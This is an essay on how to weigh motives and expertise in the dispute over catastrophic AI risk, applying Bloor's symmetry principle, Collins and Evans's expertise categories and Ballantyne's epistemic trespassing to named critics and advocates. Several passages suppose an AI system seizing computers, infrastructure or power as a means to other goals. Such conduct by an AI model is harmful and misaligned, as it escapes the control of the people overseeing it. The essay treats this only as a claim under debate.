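Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. It is therefore safer to work through an argument before looking up who paid for it, and to consider the author's finances only when judging the parts that have to be taken on trust.

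## Applying the same test to both sides

Discounting testimony because of the speaker's motive goes wrong when a reader does it only to opponents. Someone who looks up the shareholdings of every critic of AI risk arguments, but never those of the people making the arguments, will end up with many reasons to distrust the critics, whether or not they are right. In the 1970s, the sociologist of science David Bloor addressed a similar problem by proposing the symmetry principle, which holds that the same types of cause should explain true beliefs and false ones.

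### The sociology of error and the strong programme

Before Bloor, people who studied scientific disputes usually accepted the verdict of the leading scientists, then explained the losing side's false beliefs by ambition, politics, religion or ignorance. They thought the winners needed no such explanation, since the evidence had convinced them. Opponents of this approach called it the sociology of error. The philosopher Larry Laudan defended a version of it in 1977 under the name "arationality assumption". Freedman (2005) describes it in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain* as the rule that sociologists may explain a belief only if nobody can explain it by its rational merits.

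Bloor called his alternative the strong programme. He developed it at the University of Edinburgh with the sociologist Barry Barnes and the historian Steven Shapin. In Briatte (2007), *Interview with David Bloor*, he recalls that all three were about 24, with scientific training, when the university hired them to teach science students about society. Iseda, in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, summarises the four requirements that Bloor set out in his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery*:

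- Causality: say what brought a belief about, including causes that are not social.
- Impartiality: explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones.
- Symmetry: use the same types of cause for both.
- Reflexivity: accept that all this applies to sociology too.

Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse. A historian might attribute one chemist's belief in a correct theory to experiments and a rival's belief in a mistaken theory to vanity. This satisfies impartiality because it explains both beliefs, but it breaks the symmetry principle because it uses a different type of cause for each.

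Bloor, in *Rationalism, Supernaturalism, and the Sociology of Knowledge*, compares the sociology of error to an old way of writing church history. Those church historians attributed correct doctrine to divine inspiration, and heresy to worldly ambition, ignorance or sin. Laudan had written that when a thinker does the rational thing, "we need enquire no further into the causes of his action". Bloor replaces the thinker with a Christian and "rational" with "orthodox", and the result is a fair statement of the church historians' method.

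Bloor also thinks that anyone who looks for interests on only one side of a scientific dispute will miss half of them, because the circumstances that create interests "generally create them in opposing pairs". A scientist who made her name with a theory wants it to survive, but her rival will gain reputation if it fails.

### Laudan's objection

Laudan divided the symmetry principle into three claims, which Feher (1996) quotes. Under epistemic symmetry, the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs. Under rational symmetry, the same types of cause explain rational and irrational beliefs, and under pragmatic symmetry, successful and unsuccessful ones.

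In arguing against rational symmetry, Laudan calls a belief rational if the person can give reasons for it and had those reasons before adopting it. An irrational belief is formed without such reasoning. If an engineer reads a set of test results and concludes that an AI model can write malware, her reasons explain her belief. If her neighbour believes the same thing because of a film he half remembers, something other than reasons has to explain his belief. Laudan concludes that the two beliefs have different types of cause.

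Bloor answered in 1981 that Laudan changes his definition of "rational" during his argument. According to Feher, Bloor's complaint was that Laudan first uses the word to describe what someone did and later to judge how well they did it, and that he first applies it to individuals and later to groups.

Feher adds her own objection, using an example from the philosopher W. H. Newton-Smith. Suppose someone believes there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. He had a reason before he formed the belief. If that makes the belief rational, then hardly any belief is irrational, since nearly everyone can give some reason for what they think. If Laudan replies that it is a terrible reason, he concedes that reasons can also cause irrational beliefs.

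Freedman's objection to Bloor is harder to answer. She accepts his view that standards of reasoning come from society. Those standards still influence what people believe, but she doubts that they are the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. Someone who gives up a belief because it contradicts their other beliefs has responded to a standard of consistency, and an explanation that treats this as just another social pressure leaves out the most important part of why they changed their mind.

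Freedman seems to be right, but a weaker rule than Bloor's is enough for a reader of AI critiques. The reader should look equally hard for reasons and interests on each side, without assuming that one side has only reasons and the other only interests. Laudan's objection doesn't apply to this rule, because the rule allows that reasons can explain beliefs.

### Equal curiosity is not equal belief

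Bloor's symmetry principle asks for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. People often take it to mean that both sides of a dispute are equally likely to be right, which Bloor told Briatte is a misreading. The principle would make no sense unless some beliefs were true and others false.

Many people in the Republic of Ireland believe that the bread and wine at mass become the body and blood of Christ, while many in Northern Ireland believe that they only represent his body and blood. The sociologist Harry Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, explains both beliefs by upbringing. Either group could still be right, because a belief learned from one's parents may be true.

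Collins warns that an analyst who explains only one side's beliefs by upbringing or interest must already know which side is wrong, and that this supposed knowledge may come from the analyst's own upbringing. He has no strong objection to one-sided explanations once nearly everyone has agreed for decades, though he doubts anybody would learn much from them. The claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk is nowhere near that level of agreement.

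But a policymaker also has to decide what to believe, and a case Iseda describes shows why an account of people's motives isn't enough for that. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists couldn't reproduce his result, and by 1975 they agreed that something was wrong with his experiment. Collins interviewed many of them and found that they judged one another partly by personality, nationality and the reputation of their laboratories. Allan Franklin replied that they also had good scientific grounds. Some had tried Weber's own method of processing the signal and still found nothing, and Weber had admitted an error in analysing his data. A reader could accept everything Collins found about the physicists' prejudices and still conclude that Weber was mistaken.

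### Captives of controversy

Even a fair-minded study of a dispute can help one side more than the other. Scott, Richards and Martin (1990), in *Captives of Controversy*, describe how this happened to each of them when they tried to apply the same analysis to both sides of an ongoing dispute.

Pam Scott studied a plan by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to import live foot-and-mouth virus into a new animal health laboratory. Farmers feared an outbreak that would close their export markets. Supporters of the laboratory called the farmers irrational and said a few scientists were stirring them up to protect their own research budgets. Opponents accused CSIRO of empire-building. Scott had no stake in the outcome and meant to stay neutral, but she described the politics behind CSIRO's decisions as well as the farmers'. Farmers' groups invited her to speak, while a supporter of the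 laboratory called one of her papers a "mischievous beat-up". Brian Martin had a similar experience studying the fluoridation of drinking water. Opponents of fluoridation circulated his papers. When he sent a draft to the people he had interviewed, one leading supporter refused to be associated with it and another asked not to be mentioned.

The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could control or relieve cancer, but two trials at the Mayo Clinic found against the claim. Evelleen Richards compared how doctors had evaluated vitamin C with how they had evaluated two orthodox cancer drugs, and sent her paper to both sides. Charles Moertel, one of the oncologists behind the trials, praised the first part as objective but said that the second, on orthodox treatment, had degenerated into a diatribe. Pauling congratulated her. His institute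 later gave her an office and months of access to its files, and came to regard her as the "official unbiased historian" of the dispute.

Scott and colleagues conclude that a symmetrical analysis is "almost always more useful" to the side with less scientific authority. Most accounts of a dispute present the orthodox view as the one based on evidence, so examining both sides' interests removes an advantage that only the orthodox side had. Scott and colleagues also call the neutral analyst a myth.

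Collins, in *Captives and Victims*, agrees with almost all of this but rejects the last step, because an analyst can use a neutral method while knowing that the results will help one side. Some physicists refused to work on nuclear weapons because they feared the consequences, but they didn't think those consequences had biased the physics. This is a good reply, and it also applies to the AI dispute. If someone audits the motives in that dispute and the results please one camp, that is no evidence that the auditor favoured it.

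*Captivity and Commitment* (Martin, 1998) clarifies that the finding concerns scientific authority, and that the side with more of it may not have more money or power. In a dispute between dying smokers and a tobacco company, a symmetrical analysis would probably help the company, because it has less scientific authority. When Martin circulated a paper on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet, a prominent critic of the theory welcomed the paper and some of the theory's supporters were hostile. The supporters had more scientific authority, but the US Department of Defense was on the critics' side.

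The finding rests on a handful of case studies, several by the people who proposed it, so it is better treated as a warning than as a law. Richards noticed another problem that may be just as important. Pauling had opened his files and his opponents had not, so she could document his side's motives in far more detail, and readers might conclude that his opponents had fewer. The same could easily happen with AI. People worried about catastrophe have argued on public forums for years, and anyone can search the archives for signs of ambition or group loyalty, while a chip maker's internal discussions are much harder to get.

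### Which side has the authority in AI?

In the AI dispute, the side that benefits from applying the same test to both has changed over time. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a 2009 panel of the main American association for AI research, which was sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Yampolskiy adds that the field of AI safety grew up outside universities because most mainstream researchers doubted the danger. A symmetrical analysis would probably have helped those warning of the danger at that time.

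Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, warn that AI could be catastrophic. Alexander also cites a large 2024 survey in which more than half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Scientific authority has moved towards the broad claim that the risk deserves attention. If Scott and colleagues are right, a fair audit of motives would now tend to help the objectors.

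Political power hasn't moved in the same direction, as Trump's posts in September showed. Neither side has authority on every question, so a reader has to ask about authority again for each claim. Nobody has run a trial of superintelligence comparable to the Mayo Clinic's trials, and a famous computer scientist has no special authority on whether a machine could kill every human.

### One-sided explanations from each camp

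Both sides of the AI dispute practise the sociology of error, explaining their opponents' views by what has gone wrong with the opponents. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, compares people who doubt AI risk to people who deny climate change, and adapts some of his definitions from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He sorts the doubters into groups. Some have no expertise or the wrong kind. Others haven't read the literature or have met only weak versions of the arguments, and still others are sceptics by profession. A final group has a conflict of interest or suffers from biases such as optimism and the fear of losing self-worth to a machine. None of these groups covers someone who read the best arguments carefully and found them weak, which Yampolskiy says would be "difficult for a sharp mind" to do.

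Yampolskiy writes that people whose careers, funding and prestige depend on the unobstructed development of AI will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. Bloor's trick of swapping the words turns this into the claim that people whose careers, funding and prestige depend on fear of AI might find it equally hard to accept that it is safe. The claim is just as plausible after the swap, so it gives no reason to prefer one side.

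Yampolskiy questions the sceptics' motives, but he also answers dozens of their objections on the merits. He says doubt about future superintelligence should count as scepticism rather than denial, because the evidence is weaker there. He discloses that he would benefit if AI safety flourished as a field, and he suggests that juries of scientists from other fields might judge the evidence, because AI safety researchers have biases too. This is close to what Bloor meant by reflexivity, but it comes at the end of the paper and doesn't change Yampolskiy's diagnosis of the sceptics.

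Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the opposite diagnosis in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. He argues that AI companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. He points out that executives, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in March 2023 but none of them paused. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened their profits. Official documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was warning of extinction and praising the companies' voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

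This sequence fits sincere alarm about as well as it fits a company strategy. AI systems improved dramatically in late 2022 and early 2023, which would have alarmed sincere researchers and officials at the same time. Kayser-Bril also remarks that no other industry has behaved this way, and that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. He takes this as a sign of a radically new strategy, but doesn't consider that it could equally be a sign that some of the people involved believe what they are saying. Nor does he ask what AlgorithmWatch might gain if politicians went back to worrying about the harms it investigates.

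Yampolskiy and Kayser-Bril both compare their opponents to the tobacco industry. Yampolskiy likens people who say AI is safe to cigarette makers who said smoking was safe. Kayser-Bril thinks people who say AI is dangerous have found a better way to avoid regulation than the cigarette makers did. Since the same comparison can so easily discredit either side, it does little to show who is right.

### An audit of incentives

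A fairer method is to list both sides' incentives under the same headings. Some of the incentives in the table come from the sources already discussed, and others are obvious from people's jobs.

| | Those who warn | Those who object |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Alarm may impress investors or bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals. Some funders of safety campaigns own Anthropic shares, and Jacob Coxon owns OpenAI shares. | Strict rules could reduce sales of chips and models. Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, according to Alexander. |
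| Career | Safety research grows when people fear AI, as Yampolskiy admits of his own field. | A moratorium would stop many developers' work. Scholars of present harms lose attention when extinction dominates the news. |
| Politics | Many want regulation, and Johnston agrees that well-funded groups promote the warnings. | Industry-linked groups such as Leading the Future oppose regulation, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funds some of that advocacy, according to Johnston. |
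| Group loyalty | Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, and some share houses and parties with company staff. | Many belong to the technology right. Others belong to academic circles that dislike effective altruism. |

Every box in the table is filled, as Bloor's remark about opposing pairs would suggest. The incentives may still differ in size, and the table can't show how strongly any of them affects a given person.

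People's sacrifices are sometimes better evidence of their motives. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo may still have wanted influence or the respect of his friends, but his willingness to risk that money is evidence against greed as the explanation for his warnings. The same standard favours some objectors. Gary Marcus, for example, defended Coxon against false stories that would have helped Marcus's own case.

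Each column also groups together people with different interests and views. Steven Pinker doesn't sell chips, so Nvidia's profits are no reason to discount what he writes, and an academic safety researcher isn't responsible for Anthropic's plan to sell shares. Some of the people who most want AI stopped also distrust other safety advocates. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Like Kayser-Bril, he alleges industry influence, but from the opposite direction, because he thinks these ties make the movement too weak an opponent of the companies.

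### Would they say it anyway?

An audit only lists possible motives. A reader can test whether a motive affects what people say by asking what they would say without it. If a desire for profit explains the warnings about AI risk, people with nothing to sell should warn less, and people who are now executives should have started warning around the time they acquired something to sell.

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has long taken AI risk seriously, uses this test against the theory that AI safety is a corporate plot. He considers every version of the theory "clearly false", whether the supposed aim is to advertise the product, distract people from present harms or shut out competitors.

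He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Besides academics, he cites people who left in order to give warnings, such as Kokotajlo, Coxon and Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research non-profit. These examples are strong evidence that the warnings don't depend on a company salary, but weaker evidence that the two groups are *equally* worried, since showing that would take comparable figures for both. People who leave a company unworried don't usually write a resignation letter to say so, which makes those who write about their worries a selected group. Hinton isn't a perfect example of an outsider, since he worked for Google until 2023.

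Alexander's best evidence is the dates. In October 2013 Dario Amodei took part in a 62-page discussion of the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the subject. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Alexander says that Amodei didn't work in technology, so it is hard to see how a financial stake in Anthropic could explain his part in it. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he hoped competing organisations could cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money. Amodei's 2026 proposal to pace the frontier therefore looks much like an idea he was already promoting before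 he had a company of his own.

Finally, Alexander says the plots would be incredibly stupid if they were real. This is less persuasive, since companies sometimes adopt stupid strategies.

The best reply to Alexander is to drop the claim of a plot and keep the claim about motive. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the extinction story worked and used it than that they agreed on it in secret. An executive could have believed in the danger since 2013 and still choose when to mention it, how loudly, and which laws to recommend in response. Evidence of early belief doesn't count against this version. To test it, someone would have to compare a company's public warnings with its private estimates, and see whether the warnings get quieter when they would be bad for business. It would also help to know whether the company supports rules that cost it more than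 they cost its rivals.

Another reply is that Alexander's dates rule out only one kind of motive. Amodei had no AI company in 2013, but he was talking to a small group who shared his concern, and loyalty to such a group can also shape beliefs. His beliefs in 2013 also don't show what the heads of other companies believe. Alexander's evidence defeats the claim that Amodei invented his fears to sell a product, but it doesn't show that his company's present policies are disinterested, and it isn't evidence that the fears are correct.

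Objectors deserve the same test, and many of them pass it. Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Readers will probably infer that he isn't worried because of the company. But LeCun was already saying at Meta, before he had that company, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. Meta had its own interest in the question, so his case is less clear than Amodei's in 2013. Pinker's is clearer than LeCun's, because he made the same argument in a 2018 book without running an AI company. If early statements clear Amodei of inventing his view for profit, they should clear Pinker too.

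### Ten thousand tweets

Money may still determine which sincere opinions people hear. Two and a half weeks after Coxon resigned, Johnston published an article in which he tried to find out who was spreading the backlash against AI safety. With the help of AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets by keyword search. He identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine predated Coxon's resignation but spiked right after it. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry.

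These ties are worth knowing about, and other researchers could check them. But the spike doesn't show that anyone coordinated the posts. Coxon's resignation was the biggest AI story in years, and people who sincerely disliked his message would have posted more that week anyway. Johnston chose accounts because they promoted the backlash, and he doesn't report the same analysis for accounts that promoted the warnings. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the objectors were unusually organised. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think safety fears are industry hype. This counts against the idea that the industry produced the whole backlash.

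Johnston's evidence resembles Parker Thayer's earlier evidence against the other side, which was that safety campaigners spread Coxon's post in its first minutes. A reader who thinks Thayer exposed a conspiracy should think Johnston did too, and a reader who finds either case unconvincing should probably find both unconvincing. In both cases, organised people promoted a message they agreed with. Evidence of payment, or of many accounts using the same wording before the news broke, would show more than that.

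Johnston has a stake too. He founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies and criticises them when they fall short on safety, and it would look better if its critics turned out to be industry mouthpieces. His stake justifies checking which keywords and accounts he chose, where his own views could most easily have affected the result, but the ties he documents still deserve attention. To his credit, Johnston writes that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism, and that the charge of running an influence campaign fits the accusers "just as much as it fits their targets".

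### When opponents agree

If people with opposed motives make the same claim, no single motive can easily explain it. Their agreement is therefore more valuable than agreement among the same number of people from one camp, provided their motives are opposed on that particular question.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement says that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They included Pinker and Max Tegmark, who leads the institute behind the 2023 letter asking for a pause. The Center for AI Safety counted more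 than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Pinker and Tegmark disagree about how dangerous AI is, so it is striking to see their names together, but the wider group's motives for criticizing Anthropic may not conflict. An accelerationist has good reason to embarrass a company that calls for the whole industry to slow down. A safety campaigner who wants binding laws has a reason to show that a company with a careful reputation can't be trusted to regulate itself. Both can sign the same sentence for opposite reasons without saying anything against their own interests.

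The signers also endorsed only what the text says. Someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity can consistently say that Anthropic's actions don't match its warnings, so the signatures are almost no evidence for or against the catastrophic-risk claim. Because all 1,000 signatures are on one organisation's text, they don't represent 1,000 independent judgments. Readers can check the charge about the dropped commitments without relying on the signers, by comparing the company's old policy with its new one. For the claims that do rest on the signers' word, the strongest evidence would be signatures from people or groups with something to lose by signing, such as Anthropic's own shareholders or the safety groups they fund.

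## Judging what each critic is expert in

After allowing for motive, a reader still has to ask what each speaker knows, because a paid lobbyist may know the subject very well and a critic with nothing to gain can be wrong out of ignorance. A famous prize or a senior job at an AI company settles this question less often than people assume, because the catastrophic-risk claim draws on several fields.

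### Knowing a field and working in it

Governments often have to decide technical questions before scientists agree on them. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, asked whose knowledge should count when that happens. (This is Harry Collins, who interviewed the gravitational-wave physicists, writing with the sociologist Robert Evans.)

Collins and Evans divide the study of science into three waves. In the first, during the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists assumed that scientific training gave people authority in their own field and often in others. The second wave began in the early 1970s and includes Collins's earlier work. It showed that experiments alone do not end disputes, and that people without scientific qualifications can have relevant knowledge. But it left sociologists with no way to say who isn't an expert, which Collins and Evans call the "Problem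 of Extension". Their third wave treats expertise as something real that a person can have or lack.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two main kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do research in a field, while interactional expertise is command of the field's language and reasoning without that ability. After years among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins could discuss their work with them, but he couldn't have built a detector. A journalist who has covered machine learning for a decade might be in the same position. She can probably tell whether an objection is new and whether researchers have already answered it, but she can't run the experiment that would settle it.

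Some people have contributory expertise but no certificate. Collins and Evans call them "experience-based experts" and reject the phrase "lay expertise", since a layman is by definition not an expert. One of their cases is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills in 1986, government scientists gave advice that took little account of how hill sheep graze, which the farmers knew in detail. In the case of AI, an engineer who has kept a power grid running for 20 years is an expert on what a hacker could do to it, even if she has never published a paper. Collins and Evans stress that such people belong to small specialist groups, so using a chatbot every day doesn't make someone an expert of this kind.

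Collins and Evans also separate expertise from political rights. Every citizen may have a say in how much risk a country should accept, but that doesn't qualify them to judge whether a method for reading a model's internal states works. For a purely technical dispute, the people who count are the "core-set", the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on it, often only a dozen or so. (Martin Weinel later drew on this work for his criteria for spotting counterfeit controversies.)

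Some of Collins and Evans's colleagues objected that nobody can identify the real experts until a dispute is over. The two reply that politicians have to choose advisers before then anyway. That is true, but it doesn't help a minister decide which of two confident professors to believe.

### Five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up the minister's problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things a layperson can use when two experts disagree, and finds a weakness in each:

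1. The experts' arguments. A layperson usually can't check the technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Unfortunately, skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.
2. Agreement from other experts. Numbers mean little if the others are repeating what one of them said.
3. Other experts' appraisals, including degrees and jobs. Universities certify people who have learned their methods and accept their basic claims, so a credential is partly another form of agreement.
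4. Interests and biases. Often both experts have them. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because the colleagues who could vouch for an expert share it too.
5. Track records. Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence. Most people can't work out when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. The weakness is that the layperson has to wait for the day.

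Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show how much a second expert's agreement adds. Suppose one expert endorses a claim, and she is four times as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false, which is a ratio of 4. A second, equally reliable expert then agrees. If he reached his view independently, the combined ratio is 16. If he tends to follow her, and agrees with her 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, his agreement multiplies the ratio by only 1.5, to 6. If he agrees 90% of the time in both cases, it adds nothing. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group who take their views from one another. In the AI dispute, this means that agreement within a camp is weaker evidence if its members all learned the subject from the same few essays.

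The Parliament of Australia's guide for legislators, *Expertise and public policy*, turns similar criteria into questions a policymaker can ask, such as "who has the numbers on their side?" But a philosophy paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that such tests won't reliably give a novice a better justified judgment. That objection seems reasonable for the catastrophic-risk claim as a whole, since both sides have Turing Award winners and financial interests, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The tests work better on narrower questions, where one side may have all the relevant experience.

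### Epistemic trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) opens with the example of Linus Pauling, who promoted vitamin C as a cancer treatment. An epistemic trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgment in another where they lack competence. For Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Pauling had Nobel prizes in chemistry and peace, but neither gave him an oncologist's evidence and skill.

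Trespassing is easy to do by accident when a question needs evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls these questions "hybridized" and gives the example of what killed the dinosaurs, which geologists, climatologists and palaeontologists all study. A geologist who answers it from geology alone is trespassing, even though the question belongs partly to her own field. If she realises this, she should become less confident, unless she has one of three defences:

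- the other field has no evidence or skills that bear on her answer;
- her own field's evidence settles the matter conclusively;
- her skills transfer to the other field.

Ballantyne thinks all three are rarely available. If one field's evidence settled a hybridized question, it would be odd for people to keep arguing about it. Skills sometimes transfer. In a 1941 experiment, Cincinnati schoolboys shot at an underwater target with a BB gun. When the experimenters changed the depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it again. But both tasks involved the same principle. Attempts to carry skills between distant fields often fail, and Ballantyne adds that people who fail often believe they have succeeded.

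Noah Smith, an economics writer, objects in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a serious problem in the AI dispute, because if AI safety researchers define experts as people who know their literature, nearly every outside critique becomes a trespass. Machine-learning engineers could just as easily define experts as people who train models, and shut out the philosophers who raised the alarm. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers allow, but only for people who know whom to defer to and how. It is a good sign when outside critics can say what the specialists believe and why before explaining where they disagree.

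Ballantyne also thinks trespassers can legitimately investigate another field's questions without holding confident opinions about them, and can make conditional claims. A machine-learning researcher can say, "*If* a model with these skills could disable the grid, then developers couldn't reliably stop it from trying." Whether the model could disable the grid is a question for a security engineer, and the researcher needn't take a position on it.

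### Six questions inside one claim

The catastrophic-risk claim depends on at least six kinds of question. For each, the table lists some critics and some advocates (people who warn of catastrophe) with relevant knowledge.

| Question | Critics with standing | Advocates with standing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning: can developers build systems that surpass people, and control their goals? | Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Evan Hubinger |
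| Security: could such a system seize computers, weapons or infrastructure? | Engineers who defend grids and networks | Researchers who test what models can hack |
| Economics of adoption: how fast will organisations hand work and decisions to AI? | Economists and historians who study how technologies spread | Economists with data on how companies use AI |
| Forecasting: how likely is each step, and when? | Forecasters with good records who expect slow change | Forecasters with good records who expect fast change |
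| Ethics: how should society weigh a small chance of extinction against present harms? | Scholars of AI ethics, and people whom AI already harms | Moral philosophers such as Nick Bostrom |
| Politics: will companies and governments act in time? | Officials who have regulated other technologies, and David Sacks on the Trump White House | Political scientists such as Allan Dafoe, and former employees on how their companies respond to pressure |

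Hardly anyone appears in more than one row, although most of the people named speak about several. Dario Amodei knows how his company trains models, but his warning about AI agents taking over the internet is partly a claim about network security, so a reader should want to hear from people who defend networks. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, have a similar gap. They are computer scientists, but the central claim of "AI as Normal Technology" is that institutions will adopt AI slowly, and economists have studied the adoption of technology for longer. In both cases the reader can look for specialists who confirm the claim.

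Steven Pinker has relevant expertise for half of his argument. As a psychologist, he can speak with authority on why evolved animals such as humans want to dominate one another, but whether a trained machine will acquire a similar desire is a question about machine learning. Jensen Huang knows more than almost anyone about the supply of AI chips, but this gives him no special insight into whether fears of losing control are "science fiction". As with motive, his lack of expertise weakens his testimony but not any argument that others can check.

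Expertise works differently in the ethics row. A philosopher can show that someone's views about risk are inconsistent, or explain what follows from valuing future generations. But neither a philosopher nor an engineer can decide for everyone how much danger is acceptable.

### Is anyone expert on the whole claim?

Probably nobody is an expert on the whole claim about AI risk. The claim is hybridized in Ballantyne's sense, meaning that it draws on several fields, and no one has enough evidence and skill in all six areas. AI safety researchers come closest, since many have contributory expertise in controlling models and interactional expertise in several other areas. But knowing how the parts of an argument fit together doesn't make someone an expert on each part.

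One solution is to collect conditional judgments from different specialists and multiply them. Suppose machine-learning researchers put the chance of building an uncontrollable system at 50%, security experts put the chance that such a system would seize critical infrastructure at 40%, and others put the chance of a catastrophe after that at 10%. The product is 2%. If each estimate is twice the true value, the right answer is 0.25%, and if each is half the true value, it is 16%. Errors of this size would be modest for questions this hard, but together they can make an emergency look like a remote danger, or the reverse. The method also omits any route to catastrophe that doesn't pass through these three steps.

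Some advocates see the disagreement among experts as a warning in itself. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the disagreement is a sign of an immature field. It compares AI companies to physicists who build ever larger explosives while still arguing about how explosions work. This is a fair reply to anyone who finds the disagreement reassuring, but an immature field is also a poor basis for confident predictions of disaster, including the one in the book's title.

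### "They have not engaged with the arguments"

People who warn about AI often say that their critics haven't engaged with the arguments. In a 2023 survey of sceptical views, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy wrote that the lack of urgency about AI risk "simply lies in a lack of education". But a participant in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten, said that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with substantial critiques.

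Sometimes critics haven't engaged with the arguments, and then it matters. However, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes an essay in which the economist Philip Trammell noticed that this can seem true of the critics of any unusual belief. People who hear a surprising claim decide whether to look into it. Those who find the first arguments weak stop there, while those who find them promising go on to the next round. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim, because the others have stopped looking into it.

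Suppose 1,000 machine-learning researchers hear that AI might cause a catastrophe. The idea seems plausible to 100 of them, so they study it, and 80 end up convinced. An advocate can truthfully say that 80% of the researchers who engaged with the arguments accept them.

This 80% measures how persuasive the arguments are to people who already found the conclusion plausible. We can infer very little from it about the other 900. If they all studied the arguments too, the total share of believers would be 8% if none of them were convinced, 17% if one in ten were, and 98% if all were. The 80% also doesn't show that the arguments are sound. To learn that, we would need to know how often equally sympathetic readers accept arguments of similar quality for false conclusions. If they also do so about 80% of the time, the figure is no evidence that the arguments are sound.

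A critic can't count the 900 as opponents either. Only 8% of researchers believe the case, but most of the other 92% never looked at it.

Trammell's second point is about long arguments. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each reader has an independent 90% chance of accepting each one. Only 35% of readers will accept all ten. The rest will reject the argument for different reasons, and nine readers in ten will think any given sceptic's reason is mistaken. Believers will then feel that every critic has made an elementary error, even though most readers rejected the argument, and they will feel this whether its conclusion is true or false.

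A commenter called Raemon replied to Noosphere89 that his experience was different. He had become more worried over four years, partly because he read the critics and thought they didn't understand the main points. Bad objections from capable people are some evidence that good ones are hard to find. But Raemon was judging from inside the group that had stayed, and Trammell's model predicts that people in that group will find the critics' objections poor.

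It would help if people who say a critic hasn't read enough also said exactly what the critic missed. The reply to Pinker and LeCun that a system could seize power as a means to some other goal does this well, because a reader can check whether Pinker and LeCun's argument deals with it. Without such detail, a reader has nothing to check, and an advocate can repeat the complaint however much the critic reads.

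### Familiarity and concern

Trammell's model suggests picking researchers at random, having them hear all the arguments, and counting how many are persuaded. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried something like this on a small scale. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

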